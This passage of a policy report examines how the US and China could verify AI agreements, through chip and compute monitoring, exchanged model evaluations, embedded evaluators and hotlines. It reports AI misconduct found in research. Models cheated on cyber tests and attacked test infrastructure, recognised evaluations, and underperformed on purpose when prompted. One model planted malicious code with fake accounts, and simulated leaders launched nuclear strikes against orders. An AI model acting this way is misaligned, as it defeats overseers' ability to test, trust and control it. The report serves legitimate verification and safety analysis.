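Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers: security features on chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistle-blower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four of the inspectors' tasks, so the layers would back each other up. The three main studies agree that inspectors could not rely on the technical layers today, but emphasise different delays.

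| Study | What could come early | What would take longer | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Interviews and whistle-blower programmes, with little preparation | Chip features, taps and sensors, which states could probably evade until research advances substantially | Trial projects and tests by skilled attackers |
| Harack and colleagues | Separate monitoring devices, perhaps after several months of focused work | New features on chips, which need several years | Political will and a jointly run data centre |
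| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections and cameras, at once | One FlexHEG design in under two years, most other methods after years of research | Strong political support and access to sites |

The estimate of several months applies to designing, building and installing devices for narrow purposes. Harack and colleagues say that many questions remain about installing network taps at scale, and Baker and colleagues expect precise monitoring to need millions of devices. Funding has also been limited. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and found that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no attention in early 2025.

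Once a secure chip was ready, rapid growth in computing would shrink older chips' share of the total. If the world's stock of AI compute kept doubling every nine months and every new chip were secure, older chips would make up half of the total after nine months and about 6 percent after three years. That 6 percent would still be as much compute as existed when the change began, so inspectors would need another way to monitor the old chips.

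Harack and colleagues allow five years for making rules on data-centre computing verifiable. That would end well after 2027, when the AI Futures Project puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher if nobody slows development. Inspectors who could not wait that long would have to rely largely on interviews and whistle-blowers. These work best when a secret project needs many people, and the published papers on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini name 287 and 1,254 contributors. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce such numbers, leaving fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

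## Testing practice: what exchanging model evaluations could tell a rival

Even complete chip counts and computing logs would not verify claims about AI capabilities. Model evaluations can test those claims, and governments already run such evaluations on a large scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. The developers of closed models cooperated because the testers worked for a friendly government, whereas a state behind in AI would need the same cooperation from its rival.

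### Forms of exchange

Rivals could exchange evaluations at several depths of access, and each leaves something for the laggard to take on trust.

| Form of exchange | What the laggard gets | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | The developer's own account of how the model did | The scores and the choice of tests |
| Each side runs its own tests on the other's model | Answers to questions it chose | That it is reaching the declared model, working at full strength |
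| Joint tests by government institutes | Results from methods that both sides agreed | That the leader has no stronger model |
| Resident evaluators | Internal records, unfinished models and talks with staff | That the host has not kept its most sensitive work out of sight |

A leading state that wanted to look harmless could publish low scores for cyber-attack, so published scores are close to the announcements in Fearon's bargaining game that a bluffing state can make as easily as an honest one. Scores are also hard to compare. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, that testers use inconsistent methods and may need a model's weights to reproduce a result.

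Two competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried the second form in 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Between governments, this would expose the tester as well as the host. The model would run on the leader's computers, so the leader could read every question. If Chinese testers asked an American model to attack a copy of their early-warning software, they would be giving the United States that software. They would also need proof that the answers came from the declared model, and engineers can so far provide only partial proof.

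Institutes from friendly governments have tested models jointly. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and six other members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, without China. In their first joint exercise, they tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, whether it made up facts, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. A later exercise examined leaks of private data, fraud and cyber security in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. In 2026 UK AISI agreed to share evaluation practice and research findings with its Australian counterpart and announced closer work with Germany. These exercises have given the institutes common methods, which rivals would also need, but no participant had to give a potential military opponent access to a secret model.

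### Evaluators inside the companies

The deepest access so far began in October 2026, when Anthropic admitted six METR employees to its offices. They have company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Resident evaluators are meant to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

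METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them. METR may disclose that Anthropic has removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts.

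A Chinese official would want that evidence because it bears on how fast the American lead will grow, and it was the evidence Anthropic had most reason to withhold. Anthropic had removed much less from an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. METR (2026) reviewed that report, counted five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property, and judged that the missing passages would have told the public little.

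Evaluators with good access can also disagree with their host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The lagging state would have to decide how to interpret such a disagreement without seeing the evidence behind it.

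On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on a secure workplace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication delays. Apollo will keep six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce will run a six-week pilot on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo's terms are quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They let OpenAI redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the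 agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

That last rule would be useful between governments, because an inspector who reports that "the host would not confirm this" reveals no secret but shows the other side where to look. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also recommends that evaluators start from a developer's stated claims and try to prove them true or false, much as arms inspectors do with missile declarations.

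Current evaluators, however, mostly ask whether a model might deceive its developers or escape their control, while a state that is behind fears a model that obeys the rival government perfectly. The White House could read a reassuring report from Apollo Research and still order the same model to attack Chinese networks.

Money and nationality would also affect whether the lagging state believed a report. Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their staff and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). It pays the consulting firm Accenture, which is also evaluating it, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Beijing would probably regard METR,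 an American nonprofit with British government funding, as part of the other side, however scrupulous its staff.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a more promising precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are competitors, but all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, without having to open those models to one another. An evaluator from a country that both Washington and Beijing trusted could in principle test their models in the same way. However, the American companies share a legal system in which they could sue an evaluator who leaked their secrets, while two rival governments have no such shared system.

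### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

American officials can already test many of China's best models without asking, because Chinese developers publish the weights. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found the Chinese models weaker overall and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. In July 2026 it joined UK AISI in testing Kimi K3, which scored less than half the American average for cyber-attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known flaw. In *Red Lines*, CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese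 release.

China cannot do the same with American models. The strongest ones are closed, so outsiders can only send them questions, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. Chinese researchers can get around that restriction, but the public versions refuse many requests for help with cyber-attacks or dangerous biology, so tests of them partly measure refusals. UK AISI, by contrast, has tested a pre-release version of an Anthropic model with the safeguards off. American laboratories also use models internally long before releasing them, and some are never released.

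As a result, the state with less to fear has better information. The United States can measure how far behind China's published models are, while China must estimate the American lead from company announcements and weakened versions of American models. Washington could narrow this information gap without revealing any weights by letting a neutral institute test American models with their safeguards off and pass on the scores. Washington would have to limit the number of questions, because a tester with unlimited access could extract a model's capabilities by training its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

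Downloading a model also leaves some questions about it open. The committee warns that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Its report has an annex on Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and the Chinese army's cyber force. Americans can test the version of GLM that Zhipu publishes, but not any version it might adapt for the army.

Government testers can examine closed models only if the developers agree. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released that model in September without sending it to the institute, for the first time. The institute did test its successor, Mythos 5.2, before release. A rival government would have even less control over which models it could test, and it might not know whether a missing test was due to a busy schedule or an attempt to hide something.

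### Why a low score proves little

A state that is behind in AI wants an upper limit on what its rival's model can do, but test results give only a lower limit. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or better tools. Solaiman points out that the software around a model, known as its harness, can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

More testing is of limited help because the leader can make far more attempts than the testers. Suppose a model has a 0.3 percent chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt. It would fail 300 tests in a row about 41 percent of the time, but if its owner ran it 1,000 times, it would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts on a live network might alert the defenders, but an attacker with a copy of the software can practise on it in private. The leader's larger stock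 of chips makes this repetition easy.

Once models score close to 100 percent on every test, a rival also cannot tell a slightly better model from a vastly better one, and harder tests take time to write. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a model that had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The company then relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff to judge what the model could do.

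Scores can also overstate a model's ability. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the software that ran the test. When testers accidentally set an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's systems. Human reviewers read the records to keep cheating from inflating published scores, but there might not be time for this during a tense diplomatic exchange. A lagging state that mistook cheating for skill could become alarmed without cause.

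Even an accurate score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The armed forces may also have their own version, retrained on military data. Comparing hashes of the weights would show whether a particular copy had changed since the test, but not whether another copy existed.

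Together, these weaknesses can leave a laggard willing to attack even after a clean test result. In the bargaining example, a laggard that saw a 30 percent chance of a decisive shift would attack unless its estimate fell below about 17 percent. Suppose that a leader with a dangerous model would submit it for testing 60 percent of the time, and that the tests would then reveal the danger 80 percent of the time. Testing would catch 48 percent of dangerous models, so a clean result would lower the laggard's estimate only to about 18 percent, and it would still attack. If the leader could convince the laggard that the submission rate was 70 percent, a clean result would lower the estimate to about 16 percent, and this added confidence about which model was submitted would prevent the attack.

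### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which is becoming doubtful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

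A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently. Anthropic examined this by reading signals inside Mythos 5.2 as it worked through simulated situations. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which collected these figures from the company's documents, criticizes Anthropic for not showing whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

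In July, during a UK AISI cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Newer models behaved better in replays, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). These two organisations have the best access to the evidence, so a foreign government reading their summaries has little chance of settling the question.

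Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were part of a simulation. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believed that nothing was real. A rival could apply the same rule, since an attack in a simulation shows at least that the model can attack and is sometimes willing to. Good behaviour in a simulation is much weaker evidence.

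Test recognition is a severe problem for verifying a promise that the leader's AI would refuse to help with conquest, because the promise concerns what the model would do in a real war. It matters less for measuring skills, unless the model hides them. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises the British institute's finding that some models can deliberately underperform when prompted. At that point, the institute had seen no sign of models doing so unprompted. A government that wanted to mislead a rival could supply the prompt, or train a model to do badly whenever it recognised the rival's tests. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares such a model to malicious software that stays inactive until it has left the security researcher's test machine.

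### Which military abilities a test could reach

The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces divides the work into sensing, making sense of the information and acting on it. AI belongs mainly in the second part, so a model evaluation can measure a military ability well only where that part decides the outcome.

| Ability | What testers could measure | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Attacks on copies of real software | Access already gained to the rival's networks, and undisclosed flaws |
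| Biological or chemical weapons | Expert questions and laboratory advice | Materials, equipment and skilled staff |
| Missile or nuclear weapon design | Engineering and simulation tasks | Secret test data, factories and test ranges |
| Finding launchers or submarines | Accuracy on an agreed set of images or recordings | The quality and coverage of real sensors, and the speed of the weapons |
| Advice to commanders | Choices in simulated crises | Doctrine, and whether officers may overrule the system |

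Cyber-attack is the capability best suited to testing, because software can be copied and an attack on it clearly succeeds or fails. Knowledge of biology is also fairly easy to test with written questions. CNAS cites a virology test on which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent, against a human average of 22.6 percent, although answering questions about viruses is very different from making a weapon. The military value of a targeting model depends partly on how many satellites the leader has to take new photographs, so an excellent score on old ones would mean little if it had too few, while a mediocre score could still matter if it had thousands.

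The tests are often secret. Good questions about making a pathogen more dangerous partly explain how to do it. To test whether a model could find Chinese mobile launchers, Chinese officers would have to supply pictures of them, and their choice would show which features they thought gave the launchers away. If the leading state saw the questions beforehand, it could also train its model to get them wrong to hide what it can do. Both sides could keep their tests in the jointly guarded data centres that engineers propose for checking computations, provided that only an agreed summary of the results came out.

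Rivals would find it easiest to test for dangers that threaten both, such as models helping terrorists make a pathogen, because neither state gains much by hiding how well its public models refuse such requests. But the leader has a strong reason not to share its best model or its score on abilities that could produce a decisive military advantage.

### Opening military models to inspection

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that governments should go beyond testing and inspect military AI directly. They propose that states agree on which parts of a military system to share, such as model weights, code, training data and logs, under terms that protect privacy. States would also have to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability and how to measure it.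 Until they did, humans would have to keep control of the systems.

One argument is that earlier treaties worked because experts on both sides could check measurements against an objective standard. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could tell two similar Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give results that the whole field would accept.

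Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear weapons against their supervisor's orders. Two governments might therefore sign an agreement in good faith but be unable to confirm that their own systems would comply with it, let alone each other's. Both studies used off-the-shelf models in invented scenarios, so the results show a risk rather than how a real command system would act.

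Sharing weights would be riskier than showing an inspector a missile, because an inspector who copied the weights would have the model itself. Privacy terms would have to let inspectors run tests on the weights without being able to copy them, which would again depend on the trusted data centres. Logs would be less dangerous to share, though they could reveal targets, tactics and intelligence sources.

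Fujimoto and Benz therefore also suggest monitoring compute, but only the compute that armed forces use. They expect computing power and danger to be more closely linked in military AI than in AI generally, and call for experiments to test this. If they are right, a cap on military compute would limit the danger without restricting civilian developers. The small models that guide attack drones are a counterexample, because they are dangerous but need little compute. Inspectors would also have to know which chips are military, which is hard when armed forces use commercial models.

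Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge these political obstacles. They compare military AI with biological weapons, where the number of parties and the spread of research skills have worsened the dual-use problem, and they expect software to be even harder to inspect. They also suggest an approach that depends less on reading a model's contents, in which each state insists that its rival keep human officers in charge of its weapons, because an enemy's officers, however hostile, are less dangerous to both sides than its unsupervised machines. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. Inspectors might watch exercises to see whether an officer could still overrule the system, but they could not be sure the same rule would hold in a war.

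## Diplomatic practice: confidence-building measures and what governments have agreed

Opening military AI to inspectors would take a treaty, and the United States and China are not negotiating one. They have agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in charge of certain decisions. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and non-binding. Such measures make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that neither escalates a crisis by accident. They do not limit what either side may build, and they usually involve no inspections.

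### The Cold War record

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive, and Moscow broadcast some of its own by radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried written messages, because leaders talking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or answer in haste.

Washington and Moscow first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and American carrier aircraft flew towards it. Soviet commanders in the area could have mistaken this for the start of a US intervention, so President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing. No clash followed, although nobody can know whether one would have happened without the message.

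The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement has better evidence behind it. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships aimed guns at each other, cut across each other's paths and sometimes collided. The agreement banned mock attacks and required captains to signal their movements and the two navies to meet every year to review complaints. American naval officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Better relations in 1972 may explain part of the fall, but the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended the thaw, and the numbers stayed down. The agreement did less to stop deliberate challenges. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail there.

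Notices of military exercises began with the Helsinki agreement of 1975, in which 35 states promised to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. In 1981 the Soviet Union held a far larger exercise near Poland, whose government was struggling with the Solidarity trade union, and left the number of troops out of its notice. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and let other members send inspectors whom the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise the following year. Confidence-building measures can therefore include verification, but in this case that took eleven years and a new Soviet leadership.

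Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have also given each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to do so. A notice helps only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an attack, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew.

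Under most of these measures, each side could check the other's conduct without inspectors. A captain could see whether a Soviet gun was pointing at his ship, and early-warning satellites could show whether a launch matched the notice. AI agreements lack this advantage, because outsiders may see nothing if an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory or a training run produces a dangerous skill.

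Washington and Beijing also have a poorer record of using hotlines. They agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998 and a defence telephone link about ten years later. In August 2022 China suspended several military dialogues after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat talks as a favour it can withdraw in a crisis, when they would be most useful.

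### Accidents and preventive war

Hotlines and notices reduce the risk of war by mistake, in which one side thinks that an attack has begun or that a critical moment has arrived. Hotlines do not address the danger in the bargaining model, in which the laggard attacks because it expects to be much weaker later. Even a well-run hotline would let the leader explain the coming shift in power but would not stop it.

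A laggard watching for a sudden jump in its rival's AI could easily make such a mistake. In the earlier example of spies looking for a secret intelligence recursion, a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong about 69 percent of the time. If the accused state could telephone with an innocent explanation, and its rival could verify that explanation for three in four of the false alarms, about 36 percent of the remaining attacks would be mistaken.

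An explanation offered through a diplomatic channel has to be checkable, because a leading state with something to hide would offer one too. A claim that a power surge was a cooling failure, backed by photographs, might pass that test, but a statement that the state has not automated its research would not. A channel is therefore more useful if the two sides can already verify some things about each other.

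### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks stopped for more than two years, which Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls remarkable given the pace of AI (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks, and met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The table compares the two governments' accounts of each agreement.

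| Agreement | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Whether AI may supply warnings, targets or advice |
| September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next meeting by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", next meeting in November, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers, what happens next |
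| November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | The two countries should work together to keep AI under human control | "Major", "involved", and whether China agreed to a military rule |

The 2024 statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the US government had unilaterally made a broader promise to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A president who relied entirely on an AI system's report of incoming missiles would comply with the 2024 statement but perhaps not with the US policy. The difference would matter in a crisis because a false warning can lead a human to launch.

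Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the September agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed the incident channel to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng a few days earlier. Lonergan quotes him as wanting the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes these exchanges as part of trade consultations. Finance and trade officials have thus shaped a channel meant to handle national security threats.

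The two governments published separate lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the AI dialogue seventh of eight. After the list, it adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That memorandum could matter more to a worried military planner than the AI dialogue, because it would connect the people who direct each side's forces.

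Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but that the Chinese list calls the technology AI throughout. The difference in terms is harmless in itself, but it shows that the two sides had not settled a common text, which negotiators will need to define an incident.

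Nobody outside the talks knows what would trigger an alert. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what kinds of incident would be covered and what kinds of notice would be given. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

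A useful definition of a reportable event would probably start with events that one side causes and that affect the other. If the Anthropic model that misbehaved in the British cyber test in July had attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken this for an American cyber-attack, and a message within hours could have prevented retaliation. Events inside a laboratory are harder to cover, because the owner of a model that had suddenly learned to break into military networks would be admitting to a new weapon by reporting it.

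On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

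### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The most ambitious of the agreements rests on Bessent's account alone. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decision that super intelligence makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, also quotes him as saying that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". His first statement covers every military decision but the second covers only major actions, so a drone that picks its own target would violate the first and might comply with the second.

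The Chinese account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military rule. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. China may accept Bessent's version but have left it out, or it may think the presidents agreed only on a general principle. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentions a separate session of the new dialogue in Shenzhen.

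"Involved" also sets a weak standard. An officer who spends twenty seconds approving a list of 200 targets is involved, and so is a president who authorises a campaign and leaves the rest to software. An effective rule would have to specify what the person must know, how long they have to decide, and whether the system stops if nobody answers.

The presidents still disagreed on other matters. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. Bessent said the best defence against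 dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Within a single week, the United States had told China both that it wanted humans in charge of its weapons and that it intended to stay ahead in AI.

### How much these measures can do

Lonergan does not count the dialogue and the channel as arms control, because they would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. She thinks both governments see a trade-off, because they are competing for an advantage that could transform intelligence, targeting and command but share a fear of what AI might do to decisions about nuclear weapons. China also judges AI by the risk it poses to the Communist Party's hold on power, a worry the United States does not share.

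Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) starts from the premise that treaties on the old two-power model are unlikely to work among three large nuclear states with unresolved disputes. It suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may have better prospects than agreements on AI or on nuclear weapons separately. The 2024 statement is some evidence for this, since neither side had to give up anything it admitted to wanting, but for the same reason it is poor evidence that either would give up something valuable.

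### Would Beijing use the talks to cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against agreements of any ambition. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded chip companies. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it would break the rules while American courts made American companies obey them, and because it is behind in models and hardware, so anything that slowed everyone would help it catch up.

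They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and with Soviet cheating on Cold War agreements. They also cite Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology and sometimes helped countries towards a bomb. As recent evidence of bad faith, they cite Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state hackers had used its software to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. About four of the intrusions succeeded. A few months before the report, China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

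Dodge and Hochberg argue that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. Claims about how a model is used are hard to verify for the same reason. But Dodge and Hochberg go too far in saying that no input to AI can be inspected, because chips and electricity can be, at least at large scale. Their own proposal that Washington control the supply of chips to China would require tracking the chips.

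The cases also differ from what the two presidents agreed. The Versailles powers knew that Germany was cheating and chose not to act, so better monitoring would not have helped. The hacking campaign shows that China, like the United States, spies while it negotiates, but not that it would break a particular promise about AI. The September agreement sets no limits that China could break. China could abuse it by staying silent about an accident, or by sending alerts designed to draw out information about American models, but either would be a nuisance rather than a strategic loss.

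Other Americans defend the talks as a matter of self-interest. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that the meetings would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. CNAS (2026) does not expect the rivalry to be resolved but thinks talks could help leaders stop a spiral into conflict, and it considers military AI the most tractable subject. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the dialogue requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. The former officials' argument may be counterproductive, because Chinese officials have a reason to say less if American officials advertise the talks as a way to learn about Chinese weaknesses.

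The sceptics' second point is that an agreement would narrow the American lead. Dodge and Hochberg treat this as a drawback, but a rival that is behind and afraid would find a narrower lead the most convincing reassurance. They want the United States to move as fast as possible to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance" in AI weapons. A government with that aim has little interest in reassuring its rivals, and a Chinese reader would find much of what China fears in their article.

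### Chinese views

A 2021 Chinese position paper, which Lonergan quotes, listed strategic miscalculation, lost trust and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers of military AI. Xi's statements since then have been broader and vaguer, but they have consistently stressed human control.

Xiao Qian argues that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition and does not have to wait for trust. Xiao was less optimistic about the military side in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, part of an earlier exchange with the American author Melanie Sisson. Any military confidence-building measure has to overcome the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe. Xiao also discussed Sisson's observation that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is. Without one, the two governments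 cannot easily agree on which incidents deserve an alert.

The Chinese and US militaries have a more practical reason to talk, according to a commentary on the Hong Kong-based website China-US Focus. AI is central to both countries' plans to modernise their forces, but its shortcomings could make those forces perform worse in battle. Generals who doubt their own AI systems have some interest in rules that delay their use.

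Scholars at Chinese state universities are unlikely to contradict official policy in public, so their articles are better evidence of what Beijing is willing to have people hear than of what its military planners believe. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps on the acceptable uses of AI in national security. Unofficial exchanges like this can test a definition before governments have to commit to it.

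### Declarations by larger groups

Wider declarations on military AI have lost the support of the United States and China. Both were among the roughly 60 countries that backed a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, without the United States or China. The United States also launched its own political declaration in 2023, which more than 50 countries have joined, though China has not. All these texts are voluntary, and none provides for checks on compliance.

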